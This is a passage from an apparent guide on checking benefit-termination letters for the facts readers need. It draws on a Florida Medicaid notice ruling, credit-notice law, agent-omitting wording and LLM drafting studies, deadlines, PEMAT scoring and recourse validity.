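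The plaintiffs had also asked her to restore coverage for the whole class. She refused, because many of those people really were ineligible, and instead ordered the state to send them corrected notices. Anyone who didn't receive a notice in time would get their coverage back until the state sent one.

### The state's case

Florida's position was more reasonable than its notices. In *Appellants' Opening Brief*, Bardos, Moore and Lukis (2026) argued for the state that due process does not require a notice to include case-specific findings or calculations. They relied partly on *Arrington v. Helms*, a 2006 decision of the same appeals court, which they said Morales Howard had wrongly set aside. At the August 2026 hearing, Bardos said a notice must at least state the intended action, its date and the reason, according to WLRN's *Judges grill DeSantis administration attorney over Medicaid termination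 letters* (2026).

On this view, a notice only has to alert people, who can then ask for the details. The brief points out that the department ran about 40 local offices and a call center whose agents could look up a person's counted income and household size. In April 2024, agents answered 444,319 calls after an average wait of about 20 minutes. Chianne D. had called the center and got her figure.

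However, the Florida Trib reports that in the same month the department blocked 744,000 calls, 53.9% of the attempts, before they reached the queue for an agent. Callers or the system ended nearly a third of the queued calls before anyone answered. These figures count calls, not people, and one person may have tried many times. Chianne D. got through repeatedly but received contradictory answers. Her first agent told her that the coverage would continue for another year.

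A deeper problem with relying on follow-up questions is that the reader has to know there is something to ask. A recipient who takes "income is too high" at face value has no reason to call and question it.

### The appeal and the revised notices

On 4 November 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the ruling. In an opinion quoted by The Florida Trib, Judge Barbara Lagoa made the same point as the error-spotting rule. She wrote that a person told only that his income is too high can't tell whether the department used the wrong income, counted the wrong people, tested him in the wrong category or applied the wrong limit, so he "does not know what objection to make".

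The court also rejected the state's argument that the layout of the notices was a separate complaint the class had never raised. It held that how a notice communicates is part of whether it gives adequate notice. A call-center agent had misread Chianne D.'s notice, and Lagoa wrote that if a trained employee could get the wrong answer about whose coverage was ending, Morales Howard was entitled to find that the notice had failed. WLRN's *Federal appeals court finds Florida's Medicaid termination letters insufficient* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the state would ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

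The ruling covers only one class of Medicaid recipients, and Lagoa wrote that it does not require every agency "to reproduce every internal calculation in every notice". A housing office couldn't determine its own duties from the ruling alone, but the reasoning does apply to any letter that ends a benefit because a number crossed a threshold.

By the time of the decision, the state had already changed its notices. The appeals court had refused to suspend the order while it considered the case, and Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026) gave 1 May as the deadline for corrected notices. The state had sent roughly a million by then. Lynn Hearn, legal director of the Project, which brought the suit, told The Florida Trib that the notices now contain what the court required. She said the information is not always correct, which is why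 it needs to be there. She thinks the clearer notices may also be leading to more appeals, which an already backlogged appeals office is struggling to handle.

More appeals could mean that readers are spotting errors, but a million letters telling people they may appeal would produce some increase anyway. Neither Hearn nor the newspaper cites a test of the new notices on readers. Florida Health Justice Project's *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* calls the new notices a hopeful sign but says significant problems remain.

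### A weaker rule for refused credit

American lenders face a less demanding standard. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific "principal reasons" for the refusal, either in the notice or on request. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a failing credit score. Under the official commentary, however, it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining that the residence was too short. The amendments that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 dealt with discrimination and special-purpose credit programs and would not change this rule.

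The regulation's sample form includes the reason "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". An applicant whose lender overlooked her second job would learn from it that the problem was her income, rather than her debts or address, but not that the lender had the wrong income. The reason is therefore specific but still fails the error-spotting rule.

A separate law partly makes up for this. If the lender relied on a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy, look for errors and dispute them. Reyes has no equivalent document, but a checker who applied the credit standard to her letter might accept the single word "income" as a reason.

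### Whether the detail overloads readers

One could object that a frightened reader will give up on a letter full of figures. Similarly, the commentary on Regulation B, a rule for lenders, says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The Florida notices were overwhelming. An official conceded that a recipient couldn't work out what was happening from the first page: "They have to read and read." But Chianne D.'s 11 pages didn't include her household size, her income or the income limit. They were long because they repeated standard text and had a section for each program and period the software had tested. Most of this described the system's intermediate steps, which a recipient can't check and didn't ask about.

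Including the facts that the error-spotting rule requires makes the message only slightly longer. The stock sentence about high income has 11 words, while Draft B's sentence, which gives the counted income, the household size and the limit, has 18.

The objection is stronger when a decision depends on many inputs. If an office tested someone in six categories with six limits, printing all of them would make the one that mattered hard to find, and a link to a table is a sensible compromise. But a recipient who can't open the link will know what income the office counted but not the limit to compare it with, so when a decision depends on a single limit, as Reyes's does, that limit belongs in the letter.

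## Checking that the message says who decided

If Dana Reyes spots the wrong income figure, she needs to tell someone who can correct it. A letter can include every number and still not tell her who that is, because it is easy in English to report a decision without saying who made it.

The plain version of the news is "The eligibility unit ended your subsidy." A writer can lose the unit in several ways:

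- **"Your subsidy was discontinued."** This is a passive without an agent. The sentence has room for "by the eligibility unit", but the writer left it out.
- **"The discontinuation of your subsidy takes effect on 1 March."** Here a noun has replaced the verb, which linguists call nominalization. A noun needs no subject, so the reader is less likely to notice a gap.
- **"Your subsidy is transitioning."** The event seems to happen by itself, and adding "by the eligibility unit" would not even be grammatical.
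- **"We have ended your subsidy."** Someone did it this time, but "we" could be anyone in a large organisation.

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) relays a similar list from research on news about police killings, where "man was killed", "officer-involved shooting" and "man dies" all leave out the officer who fired.

A passive can leave out the agent without being evasive, as in a letter that says "Your form was received on 3 January." *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) used rough search rules on research articles about AI in higher education and found 800 passives, 780 of which named no agent. It judged nominalizations the more serious problem, because a phrase like "governance is needed" suggests that someone is responsible without saying who.

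### A check for the decision-maker

Like the check for omissions, this check starts from the decision record. Otherwise, a checker might search Draft A for verbs of decision, find "we review our programs", see that it has a subject, and pass it.

1. List each act in the record that produced the outcome. In Reyes's case, someone ended the subsidy, counted the income, ran the data match and logged the income form as missing.
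2. Find the words in the draft that report each act, including nouns and events that seem to happen by themselves.
3. Ask who did it, and answer from the letter alone. "We", "our team" and "the system" don't count, unless the sender is so small that "we" can only mean one or two people.
4. Confirm that the letter tells the reader how to contact that body, and that the body can open the file.

The draft fails if it doesn't name the body that made the decision, or if the reader can't contact that body. It also needs to name whoever carried out any other act in which a mistake could have changed the outcome.

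| Words in the draft | Who did it, going by the letter alone |
|---|---|
| A: "Following our latest review" | The housing office, but a review is not a decision |
| A: "your housing support may be changing" | Nobody |
| B: "Your rent subsidy of $640 a month will end" | The eligibility unit, according to the next sentence |
| B: "It counted your income as $3,410" | The eligibility unit |
| B: "came from an automated data match" | Unclear, as is the source of the data |
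| B: "did not arrive" | Unclear who should have received the form |

Draft A fails outright. Draft B does much better but also fails, because it gives no phone number or address for the eligibility unit. A smaller fault is that its sentence about the form doesn't say which office was expecting it, which Reyes needs to know if she did post it. One more sentence would fix the main problem: "If any of these figures is wrong, call the eligibility unit on this number."

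### What software can do

Programs for *semantic role labelling* identify the doer of each verb, the thing affected, and details such as the time. In "The eligibility unit ended your subsidy", such a program should label the unit as the doer and the subsidy as the thing affected. In "Your subsidy was discontinued", it should find the subsidy but no doer. A checker could then flag every verb of decision that has no doer.

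Some tools look only for the passive voice. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) describes PassivePy, which uses five pattern rules to detect whether a sentence contains a passive. Such a tool would flag "Your subsidy was ended by the eligibility unit" even though it says who decided. It would miss "Your subsidy is transitioning" because that sentence leaves out the decision-maker without using the passive.

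Role labelling suits the job better, but it will make predictable mistakes on these letters. It would wrongly flag "Your rent subsidy will end" in Draft B, because the decider isn't named until the next sentence. It would also accept "we" as a doer, as well as the review in "A review found your household over the limit". The checker can prevent the last two errors by taking the permitted names from the decision record and rejecting any other doer. The checker must then also work out that "it" in "It counted your income" means the eligibility unit.

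### How language models leave out the doer

Counting passives is an especially poor check on drafts by language models. In Reinhart, Markey and colleagues' *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), models were given about 500 words of a human text and continued it in the same style. GPT-4o used agentless passives at roughly half the human rate, but nominalizations at 2.1 times that rate. The versions of Meta's Llama 3 trained to follow instructions also used more nominalizations than people did. A checker who counted passives would therefore tend to score a model's letter above a person's, even if nominalizations in the model's letter left out who made the decision. The study didn't cover official letters, though, and its models are not recent.

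A model that edits the message may also remove the "we" from "we decided". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when they made only minimal edits to essays. But this may depend on the type of text, since *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found more first-person pronouns in abstracts that a model had probably influenced.

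The most direct evidence comes from *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026). Three small commercial models rewrote about 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a short story told by an assigned narrator, such as a witness or a victim. Other models then compared each version with the article and looked for cases where the person who did something harmful had disappeared and the choice of narrator didn't justify it. On average, they found this in 1.4% of summaries and 8.3% of stories.

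The stories nevertheless looked better on a grammar check. Agentless passives fell from 11.6% of predicates in the articles to 5.9% in the stories. One article reported that a man had allegedly raped his former partner. The story said that a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which is in the active voice but has the conversation as its subject instead of the man.

Checking for false statements didn't reliably catch these cases either. Of 562 stories on more serious topics that contained nothing contradicting the article, 34% distorted who did what or what caused it, according to at least one judge. Two judges agreed on such a distortion in only 27 of the 562, so the measured rate depends heavily on how strict the judge is.

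Writing a softened letter falls somewhere between summarizing and storytelling. The model has to stick to the record, but an instruction to be warm gives it some creative freedom. Nobody has measured how often a model leaves out who made the decision under those conditions.

### Whether readers assign responsibility differently

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, tested how the wording of an accident description affects blame. They gave 236 students a story about a Mrs. Smith, whose napkin started a restaurant fire. Half read that "she toppled the candle" and the other half that "the candle toppled", with similar changes elsewhere in the story. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated her blame at 4.83 on average and the second at 4.01. The first group said she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, and the second said $689.

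In a second experiment, the researchers told 179 students how much blame an independent panel had given Mrs. Smith. The wording still changed the amount they thought she should pay by $153. A third experiment used the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. The 589 participants read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and many also watched the video. Those who read the second version put less of the blame on Timberlake (30% versus 39%) and more on chance (43% versus 34%).

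Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two experiments in English with a large American sample and got the original results. With Croatian students, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the penalty. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, then tested several accident stories in Croatian and found an effect on blame in only some of them, and again none on the penalty. It is therefore risky to assume that the English results apply to letters in other languages.

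These experiments differ from Reyes's letter in two further ways. Fausey and Boroditsky compared "she toppled the candle" with "the candle toppled", which they point out is not the difference between active and passive. The results apply more directly to wording like "your subsidy is transitioning" than to "your subsidy was discontinued". The participants also always knew who was involved, and the researchers asked them about blame. Reyes needs to realise that somebody made a decision and could have made it wrongly, whether or not she blames anyone. The Super Bowl result is the most relevant here. If wording can make people put more of an event down to chance, a tenant who reads that her subsidy "ends" may be less likely to ask who counted her income. That is a guess, since the experiment didn't test it.

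### What the law requires senders to name

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that turns someone down partly because of a credit report must give the name, address and phone number of the credit bureau that supplied it. The company must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. Without that statement, the applicant might waste weeks arguing with the bureau about a decision that only the company can explain.

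The duty is weaker when a lender refuses credit because of information from some other third party. The lender must then tell the applicant that she can ask in writing for the reasons, and if she does, it must disclose the nature of the information. The section does not require the lender to name the source.

In Europe, the duties are mostly to explain the software's part in a decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts a case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know how the firm had reached that assessment. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a customer must get a description of the procedure actually applied, clear enough to show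 which of her data went into it and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

The GDPR's main article on automated decisions covers only those made without human involvement, as agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. The text in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* gives people the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to listed high-risk uses and to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

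It isn't clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the article's original start date as 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed many of the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it started on time. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so an organisation could argue that the right doesn't apply to any system until December 2027.

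Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required organisations to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and required AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. A recipient could learn from this that software wrote the letter, but not whether software helped decide to end the subsidy.

The right to obtain an explanation under Article 86 also has a practical weakness, because a recipient whose letter doesn't mention any software has little reason to ask for one.

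### When software supplied the figure

In Reyes's case, an automated data match produced the $3,410 figure and the eligibility unit adopted it. A message saying "The system determined that your income is too high" would present the software as the decider and leave her with nobody to call. If the message said "We determined that your income is too high," it would leave out the software's role, and she might assume that a caseworker had looked at her payslips.

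Following the American credit rule, a better sentence would name both the unit that decided and the source of its information: "The eligibility unit made this decision, using an income figure from an automated match with the state's wage records." (The wage records are invented, since Draft B doesn't say what the office matched her name against.) Reyes needs to know the source too, because if it still lists her old job, the same error could return at the next review even after the unit corrects its own file.

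Thin evidence suggests that making the software the subject of the sentence leads readers to hold the organisation behind it less responsible. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 American students read about a medical chatbot whose advice put people in hospital. One version presented the chatbot as acting for itself, and the other presented it as the company's tool. Participants held the company less responsible in the first version after a statistical adjustment for their experience with AI. But the company's raw average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the first version (72 out of 100, compared with 69 in the second).

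If the unit approved the figure without looking at it, "Our eligibility unit made this decision" would match the record but suggest more human judgement than there was. The checker can ask the office whether anyone in the unit could have rejected the figure, and whether anyone compared it with other evidence. If nobody did, the letter should say that the office has not checked the figure. Reyes would then know that it needs checking and that she may be the first to do so.

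### Naming a unit or a person

Staff have good reason to object to being named in these letters. People who have just lost their rent money may be angry, and a caseworker who applied a fixed income limit had little choice about the result. An office that expects to expose its staff to that anger may also prefer to write "your subsidy was discontinued".

Naming the unit is enough for nearly everything the reader has to do, such as calling, correcting a figure or asking for the file. A case number lets the office trace the caseworker, so the letter doesn't have to name them. The American credit rule also requires the bureau's name, address and phone number but not an employee's name.

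Naming the unit works only if people outside the office recognize the name. "Program Integrity Division" is no help if the person who answers the city's main phone line has never heard of it, so the checker should call the number in the letter and ask for the unit by name. In a very small office, the unit may be one person whom everyone in town knows, and the unit's name then gives that person little protection. A shared phone line or mailbox would at least keep angry calls from going straight to them.

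An individual's name matters more when the reader could object to that person. If the same official ended Reyes's subsidy and heard her appeal, Reyes would have grounds to complain, but she could discover this only if she knew who did each.

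## Checking deadlines, appeal routes and next steps

Suppose Dana Reyes reads Draft B, sees the $3,410 and realises that the office has counted a job she no longer has. The letter now has to tell her what to do about it. She needs these *action facts*:

- the action itself, such as appealing or sending a missing form;
- the last day to take it, and whether the office must have it by then or she only has to post it;
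- the place or channel, meaning an address, phone number or web page;
- what to enclose, such as a case number or proof that a job ended;
- what happens in the meantime, including whether payments continue and whether she might have to pay them back;
- where to get help, and who may speak for her.

Some of these facts are the same for every tenant, so a caseworker has little reason to write them in one tenant's file. The checker may have to get them from the hearings office and add them to the inventory.

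Draft B also leaves Reyes unsure which action to take. It mentions that her income form did not arrive but doesn't ask her to send it. She could post the form, believe she had answered the letter, and miss the appeal deadline. The letter should at least say that sending the form is not an appeal, whether or not it would save her subsidy.

### Instructions that become invitations

Instructions can sound bossy, so a writer who wants to be kind tends to turn them into invitations. "Appeal by 4 March" becomes "please feel free to reach out". The invitation gives no deadline, and the reader assumes she can decline it without losing anything. In Draft A, the team is "always glad" to talk. Reyes would conclude from "always" that she can call whenever she likes, but she has 30 days to appeal.

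Accepting the invitation may not protect her either. eCFR's *General Provisions*, a page of the US government's online regulations, defines a Medicaid hearing request as "a clear expression" that someone wants to present their case to a reviewing authority. The definition is generous and doesn't mention a special form. But a person who phones a caring team, explains that her job ended and hears that someone will look into it may hang up thinking she has appealed, while the agency could reasonably think she only asked a question.

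A checker can rewrite the draft's advice as a command with a date, using only what is in the letter. Draft B's advice becomes "Appeal to the hearings office by 4 March", while Draft A's becomes "Talk to us", with no date or appeal route. The checker can then ask what the reader would lose by waiting a week or a month. The letter hides that loss if it appears in the record but not in the letter.

An invitation works well for optional steps, such as an offer of budgeting advice. It should go after the appeal instructions so that readers don't confuse the two.

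### Two deadlines

Reyes can appeal until Thursday 4 March, but her payments continue only if she appeals before 1 March. Suppose a draft leaves out the earlier date and says, "Appeals go to the hearings office, and the deadline is 4 March." A checker who asks whether the letter gives the appeal deadline will pass this draft, because it gives the correct date.

Reyes hands in her appeal on 2 March. The hearings office accepts it, but she doesn't get her $640 for March. eCFR's *Procedures* sets a usual limit of 90 days for deciding Medicaid hearings. If the office took that long, she would miss three monthly payments, or $1,920. She might get the money back if she won, but the rent would be due long before then.

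To avoid this false pass, the checker should list every date in the record together with what the reader keeps by meeting it, and require both in the letter. Draft B passes, but its wording could still catch Reyes out. "Before 1 March" excludes 1 March itself, and 28 February 2027 is a Sunday. If the hearings office takes appeals only on weekdays, her last safe day is Friday 26 February. Assuming that it does, a better version would be:

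> If you appeal by Friday 26 February, you will keep getting $640 a month while you wait for a decision. You can still appeal until Thursday 4 March, but your payments will stop on 1 March.

Medicaid has the same pair of deadlines, and they can be much further apart. If someone asks for a hearing before her coverage is due to end, the state generally can't end it until the hearing is decided. eCFR's *Notice* usually requires the state to send its notice at least 10 days before the coverage is due to end. eCFR's *Right to Hearing* lets the state accept hearing requests for up to 90 days after it mails the notice. In a state that used both limits, a person who went by the later deadline could spend 80 days without coverage before she asked for a hearing. If the notice took five days to arrive, she would have only about five days to ask in time to keep her coverage.

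The state may restore coverage for someone who asks within 10 days after the coverage ends. It has to do so only in narrower circumstances, mainly when it cut the coverage without the required warning.

A person who appeals early and loses may also have to repay the state for care that it covered only because she appealed. Someone with a weak case might prefer not to take that risk. If the housing office has a similar rule, "your payments will continue" is true but leaves out that Reyes might have to pay the money back.

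The regulations require a Medicaid termination notice to cover most of the action facts. It must give the action and its date, the specific reasons (the part at issue in *Chianne D. v. Harris*), the legal basis, the right to a hearing and the circumstances in which coverage continues. The state must also explain how to get a hearing and how long the agency has to finish the case, and tell the person that a lawyer, relative or friend may represent her. Neither list expressly mentions the last day to request a hearing or the risk of repayment, so a checker who used only the lists could miss both.

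### The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) is an established instrument from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) for assessing health leaflets, websites and videos. It scores actionability separately from how easy the material is to understand. Its instructions are in Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach's *Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) and User's Guide* (2013).

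The version for printed material has 24 items. Seventeen concern understandability, such as whether the text uses everyday language, the active voice and informative headers. The other seven concern actionability. A rater gives each item 1 for "agree" or 0 for "disagree", and some items allow "not applicable". The rater then works out a separate score for each group:

Score = (items marked "agree" ÷ items marked "agree" or "disagree") × 100

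For example, a leaflet with 12 understandability items marked "agree", three marked "disagree" and one marked "not applicable" scores 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. Raters should agree with an item only if the material meets it nearly all the time, and they must ignore anything they already know about the subject.

Here is one way to score the two drafts for actionability:

| Item | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
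| Clearly identifies at least one action | 0 | 1 |
| Addresses the reader directly when describing actions | 0 | 1 |
| Breaks any action into explicit steps | 0 | 0 |
| Provides a tool, such as a checklist, wherever one could help | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how to do calculations | N/A | N/A |
| Explains how to use charts or tables | N/A | N/A |
| Uses visual aids wherever they could make it easier to act | 0 | 0 |
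| **Score** | **0%** | **40%** |

Draft B loses one point for steps because it doesn't explain how to appeal, and two more because it lacks an appeal form and a simple timeline of the two dates, which would both help. The second point it earns is debatable because "Appeals go to the hearings office" doesn't address the reader, and the guide marks down a similar sentence about cold medicines being at the pharmacy. A stricter rater would give the draft 20%.

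Draft A's zero also depends on a judgement. Under the guide, raters mark the item on direct address "disagree" if the text describes no actions, but the guide doesn't repeat this instruction for steps, tools or visual aids. A rater who had seen only Draft A wouldn't know that Reyes could appeal, and might argue that the letter had no steps to break down and needed no form or picture. Draft A would then score 60%, more than Draft B. Few raters would be so literal, but a checker can prevent this by giving zero to any letter that identifies no action.

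### How far to trust the score

In the final round of the developers' reliability tests, two raters with no formal training used the guide to score 46 materials. They agreed on 82% of their ratings for the actionability items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.58 for these items and 0.57 for the whole tool, which is usually called moderate agreement. Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that works better when most materials get the same rating, averaged 0.75 for these items and 0.74 for the whole tool. The items were also reasonably consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.71).

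The item on whether the material clearly identifies an action was the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.35. The developers' rule was to drop items below 0.40, but they kept this one because of its theoretical importance. It is also the item that matters most for a letter like Draft A.

The developers reported rater agreement for individual items but not for the overall score, which most users rely on. In *Interrater reliability of the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT)*, Vishnevetsky, Walters and Tan later had two raters score each of 110 materials. Agreement was moderate to excellent overall, and they recommended amending the weaker items.

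The actionability score seems to reflect what readers learn. The developers gave 47 people materials about colonoscopies and inhalers, then asked them about the content and what to do. People answered 76% of questions correctly for materials that scored well on actionability and 63% for those that scored poorly. The understandability score made almost no difference (76% and 75%). However, the test used only 12 materials, and all the participants had adequate health literacy.

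Many researchers treat 70% as the pass mark. The developers chose that figure to sort their 12 test materials and acknowledged that it had no empirical basis. AHRQ's instructions set no pass mark. *Decision Support Tools for Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring in the Primary Prevention* (McKinn, Batcup and colleagues, 2022) mentions the lack of empirical thresholds but uses 70% anyway. Its 13 materials about a heart scan averaged 68% for understandability and 48% for actionability. Others have been less careful. *Evaluation of Online Patient Education Materials for Acute Myeloid Leukemia* describes the threshold as previously validated, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Effectiveness for Arabic Dry Mouth Patient Education* applies it to text written by a language model.

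The 70% threshold works badly for a short letter. If only five items apply, the letter must pass four. A letter with clear steps, a phone number and both dates would score 60% and fail if it had no form or picture and the rater thought both would help.

A false pass is also easy to construct. The draft that gives only 4 March could add, "Fill in the enclosed form, sign it and bring it to the hearings office by 4 March," and come with the form and a map. A rater could reasonably give this letter 100%, but Reyes could follow every step and still lose $640.

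None of the tool's items asks about a legal deadline, the right office, who may represent the reader, or what happens to payments during an appeal. This isn't a defect, because the developers say the tool doesn't assess accuracy or comprehensiveness. Furukawa, Okuhara and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Online and Offline Health Information With the Patient Education Materials Assessment*, add that it relies on expert ratings and doesn't fully reflect the patient's perspective. It makes sense to check the facts the reader needs to act on first, then use the tool to judge how well the letter sets out the steps.

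### Notices about Medicaid work requirements

American states are now writing many letters that depend on these facts. According to KFF's *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), a 2025 law requires 44 states to make Medicaid conditional on work for certain adults from 1 January 2027. *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a rule issued in June by CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, requires those adults to spend at least 80 hours a month on work, education or community service.

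Avery and DeBriere (2026), in *Medicaid Work Requirements & Due Process Q&A Series*, written for the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, set out three kinds of notice. Each calls for a different response:

| Notice | When the state sends it | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | Before the requirement starts, and periodically afterwards | Find out whether it applies to her, and how to meet it |
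| Noncompliance | When the state can't confirm that she meets it | Within 30 days, show that she does or that she is exempt |
| Adverse action | Usually at least 10 days before coverage ends | Request a hearing if the decision is wrong, before the end date if she wants to stay covered |

A softened draft that called all three notices "an update about your coverage" would hide these differences. The reader should respond to the second notice by sending in payslips, but doing the same for the third might not count as requesting a hearing.

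The noncompliance notice must also explain how to reapply. Avery and DeBriere say that its 30-day period starts on the day the person receives it, a date the state can't know when it prints the letter. The state could print a date 30 days after mailing, and anyone who met it would be on time. But a reader who opened the letter a day after that date might wrongly give up, so the letter would need to say that later replies may still count.

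Nebraska and Montana started early, and their letters show some of the difficulties. KFF reports that Nebraska's three-page notice, sent in December 2025, covered how the state would check compliance, the consequences of falling short, the exemptions and whom to contact. Those are many of the facts people need in order to act. However, *What Do We Know So Far About State Materials & Consumer Outreach*, from Georgetown University's health-policy center CCF, criticises the notice for its college reading level and for omitting when the state would start ending coverage. The notice told people that from 1 May 2026 "you may be required to complete work requirements".

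That "may" was partly accurate, because some recipients were exempt and a state can't always tell which. But the notice could have said "you must do this unless one of these applies to you", so that readers could work out whether they were exempt.

Nebraska's letter also didn't say how many past months the state would check. Most states that had decided by early 2026 planned to look back one month when someone applies, so a person who applies in January 2027 needs to have met the requirement in December. If a letter gives her only the January start date, she may begin too late. CMS now requires outreach notices to state the look-back period at renewal, but it issued that rule six months after Nebraska sent its letter.

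In March 2026, Montana wrote to everyone on Medicaid to say that they didn't need to act yet and that anyone affected would get another letter. That was useful, because readers couldn't safely have assumed it if the letter hadn't said so. Georgetown CCF objects that the letter probably worried many people whom the requirement would never cover. Neither state's notice mentioned that parents below a certain income are exempt whatever their children's ages. KFF and Georgetown CCF offer expert readings of the letters, and neither cites a test of what recipients understood.

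The name of the requirement can mislead people about how to meet it. Members of an advisory committee in Nevada discussed replacing "work requirements" with "work, school, and volunteer requirements". A student who saw only the word "work" might not realise that her classes count.

*Protecting Access* (2026), a set of recommendations from the Philadelphia legal-aid organisation Community Legal Services, urges Pennsylvania to put the required action and its deadline at the top of notices. It says deadlines are hard to find in the state's current notices. It also recommends that termination notices repeat how to comply or claim an exemption, because some people will not learn about the requirement until they are about to lose coverage.

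Avery and DeBriere, writing in January 2026 before courts had ruled on notices about Medicaid work requirements, point to *Brooks v. Roberts*, a 2017 case about food aid in New York. The court held that the state's termination notices violated due process. Among other faults, the notices didn't identify the months in which recipients had failed to meet the work requirement, so they couldn't tell which months' payslips to send.

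## Checking whether acting on the stated reasons would change the decision

A letter can give Dana Reyes a true reason and a clear instruction and still send her off to fix the wrong thing. Suppose the housing office sends this version, Draft C:

> Dear Dana Reyes,
>
> We are sorry to tell you that your rent subsidy will end on 1 March. Your yearly income form, due on 15 January, did not arrive. Please fill in the enclosed copy and send it back to us as soon as you can.

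Reyes posts the form the next day. In mid-March the office writes again to say it can't restart the subsidy because her income is over the limit. By then she has missed the 4 March deadline to appeal.

Draft B doesn't make clear whether the missing form is a separate reason for ending the subsidy. We assume it is, so the office ends a subsidy if either the form is missing or the counted income is over the limit. We also assume the office keeps the income figure from the data match until the tenant disputes it with proof, so submitting the form alone doesn't correct the $3,410.

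Someone trying to be gentle could easily write Draft C, because a missing form sounds like a common oversight that is quickly fixed, while an income over the limit sounds final. Nobody seems to have measured whether people or language models choose reasons this way.

Comparing Draft C with the decision record would reveal the missing income figure. But some official reviewers check only whether the stated reason is true. For example, federal rules for auditing food-aid decisions (eCFR) require a reviewer to verify from the case record that the reason given for a denial "is correct", and Draft C would pass that test.

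### Recourse validity

An explanation has *recourse validity* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) defines this precisely enough for a program to check.

Let x be the facts of a case and D(x) the decision, either ALLOW or DENY. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites as reasons, and G the facts that describe what the person is asking for. Removing G from C leaves Δ, the cited facts that are allowed to change. Then:

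RV = 1 if some set of facts y matches x on everything outside Δ and D(y) = ALLOW. Otherwise RV = 0.

The definition holds G fixed because asking for something else isn't a remedy. A student who can't get one grant might qualify for another, but she still hasn't got the one she applied for. An explanation that cites no facts has no score, so a checker should fail a letter like Draft A.

A *reason*, in this calculation, is a smallest set of facts that forces a denial whatever the other facts are. Reyes's case has two:

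- the form is missing;
- the counted income is $3,410 and the household has three people.

The income reason needs both of its facts, because the same income might be under the limit for a family of four.

An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when the facts it cites include at least one fact from each reason. If they miss a reason completely, the facts in that reason stay the same and are enough for a denial, so no change to the cited facts can help. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts works, the remaining facts must be enough to force a denial. They therefore contain a complete reason, and the explanation cites no fact from it.

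| Facts the letter cites | Touches the form reason | Touches the income reason | Recourse-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form (Draft C) | Yes | No | No |
| Income | No | Yes | No |
| Income and household size | No | Yes | No |
| Form and household size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Form, income and household size (Draft B) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row passes only because recourse validity accepts any change that would work, whether or not it is sensible. Reyes would need another person in her household, assuming that larger households have limits above $3,410.

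A letter that gives only one reason therefore always fails when the reasons have no facts in common, but any one reason is enough when they all share a fact. Arunkumar V points out that this is a known result in formal logic, restated with the request held fixed. An office can use it to work out from its rules alone, before anyone drafts a letter, which denials need more than one reason.

Whether Draft C is good advice depends on the details of the rule. It would be good advice if the office used the data match only because the form was missing, and would replace the $3,410 with Reyes's own figure once the form arrived. The missing form, the matched income and the household size would then make up a single reason.

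The check also requires someone to have identified every reason for the refusal. A caseworker who sees that a form is missing may stop there and never compare the income with the limit. The decision record would then list only the missing form, and Draft C would match it, but Reyes would still get the second refusal.

### How often language models leave out a reason that matters

Arunkumar V tested this on seven sets of rules, each turned into a program that could decide a case and list every reason for a denial. Four of the sets control access to documents or software. The other three are US eligibility rules for food aid, public housing and student aid. From each set, Arunkumar V drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420 cases.

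In six of the seven rule sets, 95% to 100% of denials with two or more reasons could not be reversed by acting on just one reason. In the seventh, a set of software permissions in which the reasons shared a fact, acting on one reason was always enough.

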